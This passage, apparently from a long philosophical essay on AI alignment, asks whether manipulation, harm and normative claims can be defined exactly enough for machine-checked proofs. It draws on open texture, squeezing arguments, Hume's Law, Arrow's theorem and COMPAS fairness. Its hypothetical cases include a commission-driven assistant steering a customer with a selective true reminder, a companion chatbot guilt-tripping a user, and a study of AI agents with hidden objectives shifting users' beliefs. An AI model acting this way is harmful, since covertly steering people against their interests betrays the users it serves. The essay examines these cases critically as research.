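Even if people settled all of that, the open texture would remain. Shapiro and Roberts discuss the word "mother", an example from Simon Blackburn. For most of history, the woman who produced the egg was also the woman who carried the child, and everyday use of the word relied on this. Fertility medicine separated the two roles, and people had to decide how to apply the word. They coined terms such as "gestational mother", which may also leave some cases undecided.

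The everyday use of "manipulate" also relies on several features that normally occur together: the manipulator is a person, has aims, understands the target, and is roughly as clever as the target. An AI system may lack the aims or the understanding, or may be far cleverer than the target.

### Replacing a loose concept with an exact one

Scientists often replace loose concepts with more exact ones. Rudolf Carnap called this explication, and in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) he gave four criteria for the new concept. It should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most uses. The rules for using it should be exact. It should be fruitful, meaning that people can use it to state laws or prove theorems. And it should be as simple as the other criteria allow.

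Carnap's example was "fish", an everyday word that once covered whales. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that excludes them. The new concept is less similar to the everyday one but more fruitful, because many more generalisations hold for the narrower group. Carnap thought such a replacement could be better or worse for a purpose, but not right or wrong.

P. F. Strawson objected that replacing an everyday concept with an exact one may change the subject. A physiology textbook, for example, would not help a man who wishes he understood the human heart. Carnap replied that everyday language is like a pocketknife, useful for many jobs, but that some jobs need a special instrument.

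Whether an exact definition can stand in for the ordinary concept of manipulation depends on what the person asking needs to know. A developer comparing two training methods may only need an exact measure that rises when users complain of manipulation. But a user who asks whether her assistant is manipulating her means manipulation in the ordinary sense. She can't learn this from a theorem about an exact definition if the definition leaves out the method the assistant uses on her.

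### How computability became exact

In the case of computability, an exact concept replaced an informal one, and hardly anybody complains that the subject changed. Before the 1930s, mathematicians could recognise a calculation by fixed rules but had no definition of one. Alonzo Church proposed that the functions people can calculate in this way are the recursive ones, which are built from simple functions, such as adding one, by a few fixed operations. Alan Turing proposed that they are the functions an idealised machine can compute by writing and erasing symbols on a tape, and these turned out to be the same functions as Church's.

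The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that formal definitions of computability capture the informal concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives the common wording that every effective computation can be carried out by a Turing machine. Because "effective computation" is an informal concept, nobody can simply state the thesis in Lean and prove it. The usual evidence for it is that no one has found a counterexample and that very different formal definitions agree.

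Smith (2010), in *Squeezing Church’s Thesis Again*, argues that something better is available. Georg Kreisel invented the method, in a paper that *On the methodology of informal rigour* (2021) dates to 1967. To pin down an informal concept I, look for two exact concepts, S and N. Everything that is S should plainly be I, and everything that is I should plainly be N. Then prove that everything that is N is also S. That gives

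S ⊆ I ⊆ N ⊆ S,

so all three cover exactly the same things.

Without its last step, the argument would not make an informal concept precise. Every man over seven feet is tall, and every tall man is over five feet, but many men over five feet are not over seven, so these bounds leave "tall" imprecise. A prover could check only the last step, and people have to accept the other two by thinking about what the informal concept means.

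Kreisel applied the method to valid arguments in first-order logic, the logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some". An argument is valid in virtue of its form if its premises can't be true and its conclusion false, whatever the names and predicates in it mean. Smith (2010), in *Squeezing arguments*, sets out the steps:

1. If an argument has a proof in a standard system of rules, it is valid, because each rule preserves truth.
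2. If an argument is valid, it has no counterexample among the whole numbers. A counterexample would reinterpret the argument as being about numbers, with true premises and a false conclusion.
3. If an argument has no such counterexample, it has a proof. This follows from the usual proof of the completeness theorem for first-order logic.

So the valid arguments are exactly the provable ones. But Kreisel's argument starts only after logicians have made the everyday idea of validity more precise by deciding that form is what counts. Take the argument "The cup contains water, so it contains H₂O molecules". Its conclusion can't be false if its premise is true, yet its form does not guarantee this. Smith thinks the everyday idea does not settle whether this argument is valid. Bezerra and Venturi (2021), in *Squeezing arguments and the plurality of informal notions*, go further and argue that arguments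 like Kreisel's do not capture a single informal notion of validity.

For computability, Smith takes S to be the recursive functions. They are plainly computable, since each has a Turing machine program that anyone could follow step by step. N is harder, because its conditions must be weak enough for every step-by-step procedure to meet. Turing's fixed tape is too restrictive, since people doing sums on paper add sheets and throw others away. Smith therefore uses conditions from Andrei Kolmogorov and Vladimir Uspenskii:

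- The procedure uses finitely many symbols, written in a network of cells, with a limit on how many links lead out of each cell.
- Each step changes only a patch of limited size, and the next patch lies within a limited distance.
- The list of instructions is finite.

Each procedure must stay within its own limits, but those limits can be enormous. A procedure that broke these conditions would require something like telling infinitely many symbols apart, which nobody with limited abilities could do. The remaining step is to prove the theorem that the procedure computes a recursive function. Since everything is finite, a mathematician can do this by giving each state of the network a code number.

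Shapiro (2006), in *Computability, Proof, and Open-Texture*, puts more weight on decisions. In his account, computability had open texture until mathematicians fixed its meaning. Everyday talk of what people "can compute" doesn't settle whether the Ackermann function, whose values soon have more digits than there are particles in the known universe, is computable. Mathematicians chose to ignore limits on time and paper while still requiring that each step be simple.

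Smith (2007), in *Church's Thesis after 70 Years*, agrees that this involved a decision. He objects to treating the move from the idealised concept to Turing machines as another such decision, because the idealisation may have left nothing to decide. Rescorla (2007), in *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, accepts the thesis but denies that Turing analysed the ordinary concept. He argues that the analysis is circular, because Turing machines handle symbols that somebody has to match with numbers, and the matching must itself be computable.

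Smith's argument is convincing for the idealised concept, and Shapiro's point about decisions is convincing for the work that came before it. The idealised concept also had an easier subject than most, because it covers functions on whole numbers, and no new function will turn up that behaves like Waismann's cat. What physical devices could compute is still an open question. Smith mentions proposals that certain exotic spacetimes would allow computations beyond any Turing machine, but he does not take the thesis to cover them.

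### Five conditions and the cases that break them

For manipulation, philosophers and AI researchers have proposed five main conditions. The influence bypasses the target's reason, or it is covert, or the manipulator intends it, or the manipulator is indifferent to the truth, or it leads people away from what they would choose under better conditions. Each gives a wrong or doubtful answer to at least one of these cases:

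- A true reminder. A travel assistant earns commission on train tickets. Just before a nervous customer books a flight, it mentions a plane crash that really happened last week.
- An open emotional appeal. A health app shows a smoker photographs of diseased lungs to make him quit. In another version, a companion chatbot tells a user who wants to log off that it will be lonely without her.
- A recommender with no intentions. A video service's software ranks videos by how long people are likely to watch, and users stay up later than they meant to.
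- A persuader more skilled than any human. It openly announces its goal and uses only true, relevant arguments, chosen and ordered to suit the listener.

The table shows which conditions hold in each case. The last row gives what seems to be the common judgement about whether each case is manipulation.

| Condition | Reminder | Lung photographs | Guilt trip | Recommender | Skilled persuader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
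| Bypasses reason | no | yes | partly | yes | no |
| Covert | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Intended | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Indifferent to the truth | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Against a better-informed choice | yes | no | yes | yes | no single answer |
| Common judgement | yes | no | yes | disputed | undecided |

Robert Noggle's survey of the philosophical literature, which Carroll and colleagues draw on, includes accounts of manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery and as pressure. The reminder is a problem for the first account, because the crash has some bearing on how to travel and the customer thinks about it before she decides. A defender could reply that her fear, rather than her reasoning, determines the decision. But the lung photographs also work through fear and tell the smoker nothing new, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that such warnings are clearly manipulative.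 So if the account counts the reminder as manipulation, it must also count the photographs.

Trickery is no easier to apply as a criterion. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) holds that deception always circumvents rational decision-making. Even if that is true, the assistant in the reminder case has said nothing false. Carroll and colleagues treat deception as only one form of manipulation, and give a similar example in which someone mentions real plane crashes to keep another person from boarding a plane.

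They do think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. People who know they are being influenced are being persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they do not. The lonely chatbot fits neither description well. The user sees what it is doing and resents it, yet she may give in. Under the definition of coercion they cite, the target has only one acceptable option, but she can still close the app. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, use guilt trips to argue that covertness is a useful proxy for manipulation but not part of what it is.

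Covertness is also hard to define for the recommender. Users may not know how it ranks videos, how its developers trained it, or even that it is running. Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is a general answer to which kind of ignorance matters. If a system acts covertly whenever its users don't understand the software, then almost every AI system does, including a good mathematics tutor. Researchers also can't rely on asking users whether a system influenced them, because users may be wrong and the question may prompt them to say yes.

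The intent criterion is hardest to apply to the recommender. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) notes that AI systems are generally thought to lack intentions, and that manipulation may emerge without any designer wanting it. Carroll and colleagues therefore use a definition that does not require a mind, under which a system intends a behaviour if people can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. One exact version, by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, requires roughly that the system had alternatives and took an action at least as good as any other according to its own model of the world. A recommender that only predicts viewing times may have no such model, and if it has one, researchers may be unable to find it.

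A definition of manipulation that leaves out intent also has a problem, because it would include what looks like an accident. For example, a system trying random actions during training may once happen to influence somebody covertly and harmfully. Financial law is divided on a similar point, since market manipulation must be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom.

Incentives are easier to formalize. Researchers draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and mark the system's decisions and the reward its training maximizes. The system has an incentive to control X if a path leads from its decisions to its reward through X. For the recommender, one path might run from today's videos to the user's future tastes, then to future viewing time. A computer can easily check a diagram for such a path.

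But the path shows only that changing the user's tastes would increase the system's reward, not that the system changes them. A mathematics tutor rewarded when pupils improve has the same kind of path through their beliefs, and would be useless without it. Somebody also has to draw the diagram, and may include separate points for "beliefs" and "preferences" even if nothing inside the system corresponds to either.

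Defining manipulation as indifference to the truth covers a chatbot that says it is lonely without regard for whether it is, but not the reminder, whose writers may have checked every fact about the crash. The philosopher Michael Klenk has a broader version that does cover the reminder, in which manipulators do not care whether their influence reveals reasons to the target. But software that has no concerns is indifferent in this sense whatever it does, even when it recommends the right chess puzzle.

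Christian Tarsney's condition handles the older cases best. He counts an AI system's statement as manipulative if it leads people away from choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, roughly with the relevant information and enough time to think. The condition doesn't require intentions, so it can apply to AI systems directly. The nervous customer would probably fly if she saw the accident statistics and had a day to think. A platform could also get some evidence about users' better-informed choices by asking them how much time they want to spend on it next month, as Carroll and colleagues suggest.

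The condition depends only on what the influence leads to, so the same remark, made for the same commission, is not manipulative if the customer would have preferred the train on reflection. That result is odd, but someone who cares mainly about effects could accept it.

Tarsney's condition is harder to apply to a skilled AI persuader. Such a persuader may be able to bring the same listener to either of two opposite choices by honest argument, and she might endorse either one after long thought. What she would choose under better conditions then depends on who presents the facts and in what order. With human persuaders, we could mostly assume that more facts and more time would weaken an unfair influence. If that assumption fails, Tarsney's condition gives no single answer, and neither does the ordinary use of the word "manipulation".

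People were judging cases like the reminder and the guilt trip long before there were computers, so a definition that gets them wrong is a bad one, though it may be repairable. The recommender and the persuader, like the woman who carries another woman's embryo, separate features that used to occur together, so past use of "manipulate" may not show whether the word applies to them.

### Whether manipulation admits a squeezing argument

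Finding an S and an N for manipulation is easy. S can be a system that secretly and deliberately lies to a user to make her do something that harms her and she would refuse to do if she knew the truth. Almost everybody would call that manipulation. N can be any system that affects what a user believes, wants or does, because a system that affects none of these may have attempted manipulation but has not manipulated anyone.

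The last step fails because it would require every system that affects people to lie to them secretly and harmfully, and the health app does not. All the disputed cases lie between S and N. Narrowing N to exclude honest persuasion would help, but that requires an exact account of honest persuasion, for which the lung photographs and the skilled persuader are also hard cases.

Computability also had several independent definitions that agreed, whereas the conditions for manipulation disagree in every column of the table. It seems more likely that people are making the word precise in different ways than that they are all describing one definite class of behaviour badly.

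A squeezing argument might still work if somebody makes the concept more precise first. Developers could decide that only effects matter, and specify which facts the user should have and the order in which she sees them. Mathematicians made similar decisions about computability and could judge them mostly by how fruitful they were. Decisions about manipulation, however, affect people with opposing interests. A company that earns money from viewing time and a user who can't stop watching may disagree about whether intent should matter. Calling something manipulation also usually means condemning it, so part of the disagreement is about values.

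Waismann's argument supports a limited "never" for manipulation, whereas mechanistic anomaly detection is a case of "not yet". However exact a definition of manipulation is, some possible system will raise a case that the ordinary use of the word did not settle, or that the definition seems to classify wrongly. The same is true of "cat" and "gold", yet vets and jewellers can still use those words in their work. A definition of manipulation can likewise work well for a known range of systems and uses, but open texture prevents anyone from guaranteeing in advance that it will suit every system that people might build.

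### The counterfactual definition of harm

Many safety questions are about harm, which has a better candidate for an exact definition. Carroll and colleagues quote a version in which an action harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off on balance without it. If W is her welfare after the action and W′ is what her welfare would have been without it, the action harms her overall exactly when W′ > W.

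Philosophers call one standard type of counterexample pre-emption. Suppose a scam chatbot persuades a man to transfer his savings at noon, and a second scammer was ready to take the same money at five past twelve and would have succeeded. Without the chatbot, the man would have been just as poor by the afternoon, so W′ = W and, by this definition, the chatbot did not harm him. The second scammer did nothing, so the definition implies that nobody harmed the man, even though he lost his savings.

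Almost everybody agrees that the chatbot harmed the man, so the definition is wrong about this case, and that makes it easier to repair than if the case were undecided. Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern have proposed asking instead whether the action actually caused an outcome worse than some default. The chatbot did cause the loss, so it harmed him if the default is that he keeps his savings, but somebody has to choose the default.

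Researchers who study changes to people's minds face a similar choice of baseline. If they compare users with how they were at the start, a news service that informs its readers looks harmful, because it changes their beliefs. Carroll and colleagues discuss comparing users instead with how they would have changed without the recommender. But "without the recommender" could mean with random videos, with a rival's recommender, or with no platform at all. And if users would have become more polarised on their own, their polarised state may not be a good standard for judging the system.

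### Working definitions in 2025 and 2026

Regulators have had to write definitions anyway. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned certain AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques. The ban applies if such a system has the objective or effect of seriously impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

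This combines several of the conditions above and inherits some of their problems. "Purposefully" suggests that intent is required, while "effect" suggests that it is not. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) discusses attributing intent to a chatbot on the basis of its designers, the product or the user, or relying instead on foreseeable harm, as negligence law does. The requirement of a decision that people "would not otherwise have taken" is open to pre-emption. Read literally, it does not cover the noon chatbot if the second scammer would have persuaded the man to make the same transfer.

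The requirement of significant harm may also leave out harm that builds up slowly. *Manipulation and the AI Act* gives the example of somebody who keeps scrolling instead of doing the laundry. Each occasion does very little harm, but the lost time can add up to years.

AI laboratories have mostly treated manipulation as a model capability. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which lists capabilities that call for extra precautions. The entry covers models with powerful manipulative abilities that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes settings. It identifies the danger mainly by how much people change and the harm that follows. Because the entry is about misuse, it fits a propagandist using a chatbot better than a recommender system that nobody meant to be manipulative.

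*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation, for its experiments, as a system covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user. The study measures how far users' beliefs shift during a conversation, and tests whether an interface that exposes manipulative tactics reduces the effect. It builds on earlier work in which AI agents with hidden incentives measurably changed people's beliefs while giving everyday advice.

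Belief shift is a sensible measure here because the experimenters gave the system its hidden objective and so know what it is trying to do. Outside the laboratory, the same measure would be much harder to interpret, since a good teacher also shifts beliefs. It could also miss the lonely chatbot, which may keep a user online without changing any belief the researchers ask about. The definition would probably not cover the chatbot either, because its appeal is open.

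### What a stipulated definition buys

Anyone can stipulate a definition of manipulation that Lean will accept. We could call a message manipulative if the system that sends it assigns it a probability below one half of being true. If a filter blocks every such message, it follows trivially that the system never sends a manipulative message, but the travel assistant's remark about the plane crash still passes the filter.

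The theorem is still useful to someone worried about one kind of lie, but it is misleading if readers take "manipulative" in its ordinary sense. An author could instead leave the word undefined, as an uninterpreted predicate, and let people judge the cases, but then the theorem can't settle those judgements.

Mathematicians have met this problem too. Leonhard Euler found that a polyhedron, a solid with flat faces, satisfies V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are its numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. The existing meaning of "polyhedron" did not settle whether the hollow cube was one. Mathematicians could count it as a polyhedron and give up the general formula, or keep the formula by adopting a narrower definition. In *Open texture, rigor, and proof*, Zayton (2022) uses this history,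 which Imre Lakatos made famous, to discuss open texture in mathematics, and concludes that formal definitions can remove open texture only by restricting the concept.

With a narrower definition, the formula is a theorem, and anyone applying it to a new solid can check whether the solid fits the definition. A developer who applies the theorem about the filter has to check whether the probabilities inside the system are what the definition takes them to be, and whether false messages are still the main way the system could manipulate people. For a tool that answers one factual question at a time, they may well be. If the developer later lets the same tool choose when to send messages and which facts to include, the theorem is still true, but it no longer covers the most likely kind of manipulation.

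## Questions with normative content

A question has normative content if part of it is about what is good, permissible or owed to somebody. For example, people who accept the same exact definition of manipulation could still disagree about whether a health app may manipulate a smoker into quitting, because a definition of manipulation can't settle when it is permissible.

At least three alignment questions have normative content. One is which values an AI system should follow. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, uses the philosopher Iason Gabriel's distinction between instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. These can conflict within one person. If a man asks an assistant to order cigarettes, his instruction is clear but conflicts with his interest in staying healthy.

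Another question is whose values count, and how to combine them when people disagree. The man's wife may want the assistant to refuse.

The last question is how much risk is acceptable. The Alignment Research Center hopes to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, and to train the model until the estimate is "acceptably small". Mike Winer, who describes the plan, does not say how small that is.

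Großmann distinguishes the normative problem of choosing a target from the problem of finding out what people want. For example, a survey finding that 70% of users want an assistant that never refuses an order would not show that developers ought to build one.

### From "is" to "ought"

David Hume drew attention to the gap between "is" and "ought" in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He observed that writers on morality argue for a while about God or human affairs using "is" and "is not", then suddenly use "ought" in every sentence. He wanted them to explain how "ought" statements could follow from "is" statements, which are entirely different. Philosophers now use "Hume's Law" for the thesis that purely descriptive premises never entail a normative conclusion. If the law is right, a theorem prover given only descriptive facts about an AI system can't prove that anyone ought to deploy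 it.

The logician Arthur Prior defended the law in 1949 and attacked it in 1960. Pigden (2025), in *Barriers to Entailment*, a review of a book by the philosopher Gillian Russell, presents Prior's attack as a pair of arguments:

1. The English drink tea. So either the English drink tea or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.
2. The English do not drink tea. Either the English drink tea or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. So all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

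Both arguments are valid. If the "either–or" sentence is normative, the first argument derives a normative conclusion from a fact. If it is not, the second argument derives a normative conclusion from two premises that are not normative. Hume's Law therefore seems to fail in both cases.

Charles Pigden proposed a repair in 1989. The first argument stays valid if "ought to be shot" is replaced with "are hedgehogs", so its validity doesn't depend on the moral words. Pigden proved that the same is true of any non-logical word that appears in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in its premises. The law therefore holds if it is restricted to words on which an argument's validity depends. The validity of the second argument does depend on "ought", but that word is already in the premises.

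The repair requires Pigden to deny that deontic logic is really logic, a drawback he acknowledges. Deontic logics have rules for "ought" and "permitted", just as ordinary logic has rules for "and" and "or". In some of them, "it is necessary that p" entails "it is permitted that p". Replacing "permitted" with "forbidden" makes that argument invalid, so its validity depends on a word that does not appear in the premise. Gerhard Schurz avoided this problem by allowing replacements only in what comes after the "ought".

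*How to Prove Hume's Law* (Russell, 2022) uses models to define when a sentence is normative. Each model contains several possible worlds, one of which is the actual world and some of which count as ideal. "It ought to be that p" is true if p holds in every ideal world. A change of norms changes which worlds count as ideal and leaves everything else the same. A sentence is normative if some change of norms can turn it from true to false.

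Her theorem is that non-normative premises entail a normative conclusion only if they guarantee it under every choice of norms. To prove this, suppose the premises do not guarantee the conclusion. Then there is a model in which the premises are true and some change of norms makes the conclusion false. The premises are still true after the change, because changing the norms can't affect them. So the premises can be true while the conclusion is false, and therefore they do not entail it.

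Prior's first argument falls under the "unless" clause because, if the English drink tea, the "either-or" sentence is true whatever the norms are. In the second argument, the two premises together are normative. They can both be true only if New Zealanders ought to be shot, and a change of norms can make that claim false.

The "unless" also covers some arguments from a plain fact to a normative conclusion. Many philosophers hold that "ought" implies "can", so that if nobody can do something, nobody is obligated to do it. Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell’s “Barriers to Implication”*, objected to an earlier version of the theorem on similar grounds, arguing that "A is necessary" entails "A is obligatory". In Russell's newer version, such arguments are valid but are not counterexamples to the theorem. If something happens in no possible world, it happens in no ideal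 world, however one chooses the ideal ones.

Russell answers the worry that an exception clause is ad hoc by arguing that the same theorem, with the same clause, covers several other barriers that hardly anybody disputes. For example, premises about the past don't entail conclusions about the future unless they include something like "this is impossible at all times".

### What survives, and what naturalists can say

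Facts alone can prove only those normative conclusions that would hold whatever the right norms were, and people rarely argue about those. Proving any other normative conclusion requires a normative premise that the proof itself can't justify.

The theorem does not imply that moral claims are matters of taste. Pigden points out that claims about the future do not follow from claims about the past, yet nobody thinks they lack a truth value for that reason. He concludes that the theorem does not support the view that moral claims are neither true nor false.

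Moral naturalists, who hold that moral facts are a kind of natural fact, can accept the theorem too. A naturalist might say that being wrong is the same thing as causing more suffering than some alternative. If so, the facts about suffering determine the facts about wrongness, but the sentence that connects them is still not a truth of logic. Facts about H₂O likewise determine the facts about water, and chemists did not discover this by logic alone. The naturalist therefore needs evidence beyond logic for the connecting sentence. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *in defense of the gap*, concludes that people who believe in moral facts can argue for a moral theory only by abduction, that is, by showing that it best explains the considerations philosophers start from.

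A naturalist could instead build the connection into the definitions, so that "ideal world" means a world with the least possible suffering. Ought-sentences would then follow from facts about suffering, but they would no longer be normative in Russell's sense, because the definition would allow only one choice of norms. Anyone who doubted the connection would now doubt the definition, which a theorem prover would accept as readily as a stipulated definition of manipulation.

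### Proving that principles conflict

A prover can still help with normative questions when people propose several principles at once, because it may show that nothing can satisfy them all. If "ought" implies "can", such a proof means that nobody is obliged to satisfy them all.

Kenneth Arrow's theorem, the subject of his 1951 book *Social Choice and Individual Values*, is the most famous result of this kind. It concerns rules that turn the rankings of finitely many people into one ranking for the group, when there are at least three options. Three conditions seem reasonable:

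- If everybody ranks A above B, so does the group.
- How the group ranks A against B depends only on how its members rank A against B.
- There is no dictator whose ranking always becomes the group's.

A rule for combining several people's rankings into one might be expected to meet three conditions: if everyone prefers one option to another, the combined ranking does too; the combined order of any two options depends only on how people order those two; and no one person's ranking always decides the result. Arrow's theorem shows that, with three or more options, no rule that works for every combination of rankings meets all three. Majority voting, for example, can fail to produce a ranking at all. Suppose three people rank three chatbot answers ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

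Proof assistants can handle this subject. *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016) describes machine-checked proofs of Arrow's theorem in Isabelle and Mizar. *Automated Reasoning in Social Choice Theory* (2014) reviews two papers that used computers to find impossibility results, some of which specialists had missed. The theorem bears on AI training because developers often combine the preferences of many raters into one reward. Großmann cites work showing that standard ways of doing this can violate basic consistency conditions. Someone still has to decide which of Arrow's conditions to relax, and Großmann notes an argument that aggregation may only relocate the normative choice.

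Fairness in prediction provides a numerical example. COMPAS, a commercial tool, scores criminal defendants by how likely they are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have received a high-risk score. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both claims could be true, and that in the circumstances they more or less had to be.

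Four quantities describe how such a tool performs on a group:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group that reoffends.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people flagged as high-risk who do reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags.

The first three determine the fourth. The correctly flagged people make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each of them, the tool wrongly flags (1 − PPV)/PPV others. Dividing the wrongly flagged by the share who do not reoffend, 1 − p, gives

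FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose the tool has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 for each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 50%, so 500 people reoffend. The tool flags 400 of them and 100 of the 500 who do not reoffend, for a false positive rate of 20%. In the second group the base rate is 20%, so 200 people reoffend. The tool flags 160 of them and 40 of the 800 others, for a false positive rate of 5%. People who do not reoffend are therefore four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second, even though the tool's flags are equally reliable in both groups and it catches the same share of reoffenders.

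Chouldechova used data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, in which 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If the positive predictive value and false negative rate were equal for both groups, these base rates would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The actual ratio was larger because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of black reoffenders than of white ones.

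A developer can equalise the false positive rates in the example, but only by making another measure unequal. If the developer lowers the first group's rate to 5% and keeps PPV at 0.8, the tool must miss 400 of that group's 500 reoffenders. If the developer instead raises the second group's rate to 20% and keeps the FNR at 0.2, 160 of its 320 flagged members would never have reoffended, so a high-risk label is much weaker evidence of reoffending in that group than in the first. Better engineering cannot remove this trade-off unless prediction becomes perfect or the base rates become equal.

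The theorem does not determine which equality to give up. The choice depends partly on what happens to the people the tool flags. If judges add 24 months to the sentence of everybody with a high-risk score, non-reoffenders in the first group serve 24 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 3.6 months more on average than those in the second. If a high score brings extra support instead, a false positive may benefit the person flagged. Even when people agree about these consequences, they may disagree about whether equal treatment of non-reoffenders matters more than a label that is equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one.

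Setting the threshold for "high-risk" is a small version of the question about acceptable risk. Suppose that missing a reoffender is c times as bad as wrongly flagging someone. For a person with probability q of reoffending, the expected harm is 1 − q from flagging them and c × q from not flagging them, so flagging is better when q is above 1/(1 + c). Chouldechova cites estimates of c from 2.6 to more than 15, which put the threshold anywhere from 28% down to about 6%. A prover can check this derivation, but crime statistics alone don't determine c, because c also depends on how bad it is to punish somebody for nothing. ARC's "acceptably small" needs a similar number, which would compare a catastrophe with whatever people lose if nobody deploys the model.

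### A moral argument in a proof assistant

Some philosophers have tried to derive moral principles from premises that nobody can reasonably reject. Alan Gewirth's attempt, in *Reason and Morality*, starts from the fact that people act. Its main steps are:

1. I act for some purpose, so I am an agent.
2. My purpose is good, at least for me.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose whatever.
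4. My freedom and well-being are therefore necessary goods for me.
5. I therefore have a right to them, which means that others ought not to interfere with them.
6. The same reasoning is open to every agent, so every agent has this right.

In *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018) turned Gewirth's argument into a proof that the program Isabelle accepts. They confirmed his claim that the last step, from "I" to everybody, needs no extra moral principle, though they had to use a special notion of necessity tied to the speaker's point of view. Another program, Nitpick, found a situation with one individual and two possible worlds in which all their axioms are true, so the axioms do not contradict each other.

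Gewirth's argument was not valid as he stated it. In *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019), Fuenmayor and Benzmüller list the implicit premises they had to add. The most important is, roughly, that if an agent must regard something as good simply by being an agent, and the thing is possible, then it ought to be so. They call this the weakest premise they could find that made the argument valid. It introduces the first "ought" in the argument, so Gewirth's proof is not a counterexample to Hume's Law.

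Another added premise is that if something ought to be so, it ought to be possible. A third is that somebody interferes with a state of affairs exactly when that state of affairs is not possible. Read literally, this implies that if a drought makes a farmer's well-being impossible, somebody must be interfering with it. A critic could easily miss that assumption in a chapter of prose.

The formal version also shows where a more serious objection applies. It has separate operators for conditional and unconditional obligation, but it defines both from a single basic notion of obligation. The proof uses that notion first for what ought to happen given my needs, and then for what others ought not to do to me. Someone who thinks that my needs give reasons to me but not to you will reject the premise about goodness or insist on two separate basic notions, and the proof contains no argument against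 either move. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's stated aim is to show that software can handle a complex ethical theory, and they say explicitly that they are not defending Gewirth's.

The distinction matters for András Kornai's proposal to use Gewirth's principle to restrain very capable AI systems. On his view, an AI system that recognises itself and humans as agents would have to respect human freedom and well-being or contradict itself. But the machine-checked proof establishes this only for a system that accepts the premises, including the added ones. A system that saw no connection between what it needs and what ought to happen could reject the premise about goodness, and the proof does not show that it would contradict itself by doing so.

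### Concepts that describe and evaluate at once

The word "ought" is easy to spot in Gewirth's argument, but in many alignment questions the normative part is inside a word that looks descriptive. Philosophers call a concept thick if it both describes and evaluates. "Cruel" is a standard example, since calling a man cruel describes what he does and also condemns it. "Good" and "wrong" are thin because they evaluate without describing much.

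Wrongful manipulation is a thick concept. A developer who wants to prove that an assistant never engages in it can try to split it into a description, D, and a premise that D is wrong. D might be that the assistant covertly leads a user to a choice she would reject if better informed. A prover could then try to show that D never occurs, and people could argue about the premise separately.

Philosophers disagree about whether the split succeeds. Suppose an assistant secretly leads a woman who wanted a quiet evening to a restaurant where her friends have prepared a surprise party. This may fit D, yet few people would call it wrongful. The developer can add an exception for harmless surprises, but "harmless" is itself partly evaluative. Those who think thick concepts can't be split expect the need for such repairs never to end, because only someone who understands the point of the condemnation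 can tell which new cases belong with the old ones. Their opponents think the descriptive half exists but is complicated. Both sides expect most definitions to fail, so a failed definition does not settle the disagreement.

"Unbiased" is a thick word that engineers use daily. Großmann gives the example of a well-known method for removing gender bias from the numerical representations of words. The method removes the association between "receptionist" and "female" but keeps the one between "queen" and "female". Both associations can be measured, but it is a judgement that the first is a harmful stereotype and the second is part of a word's meaning. The method's developers had to make that judgement before the software could run.

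Avoiding thin words such as "ought" would not make these questions easier to state formally. *Modern Moral Philosophy* (Anscombe, 1958) argued that philosophers should abandon the moral sense of "ought" if they psychologically can, because it is left over from an earlier conception of ethics. Anscombe's followers might ask whether an assistant is dishonest or unjust instead of whether it does what it morally ought to do. Those questions may well be clearer to a human being, but "dishonest" and "unjust" are thick words, which are no easier to formalize for a prover.

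### Deferring the question

Because there is no agreed list of values, some researchers would rather specify a way of finding the right values than specify the values themselves, an approach called indirect normativity. Its best-known version is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI system would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were.

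Advocates of formal-goal alignment want the goal to be entirely mathematical. They worry that an AI system may reinterpret human concepts such as "happiness" as it learns, and they think a mathematical formula would leave it nothing to reinterpret. Critics object that they do not reason about morality by formula and would not trust themselves to stay good if they blindly obeyed one. The advocates can answer that the formula could describe a process instead of listing values. For example, it could describe a person thinking about a question for a very long time and direct the AI system to act on the result.

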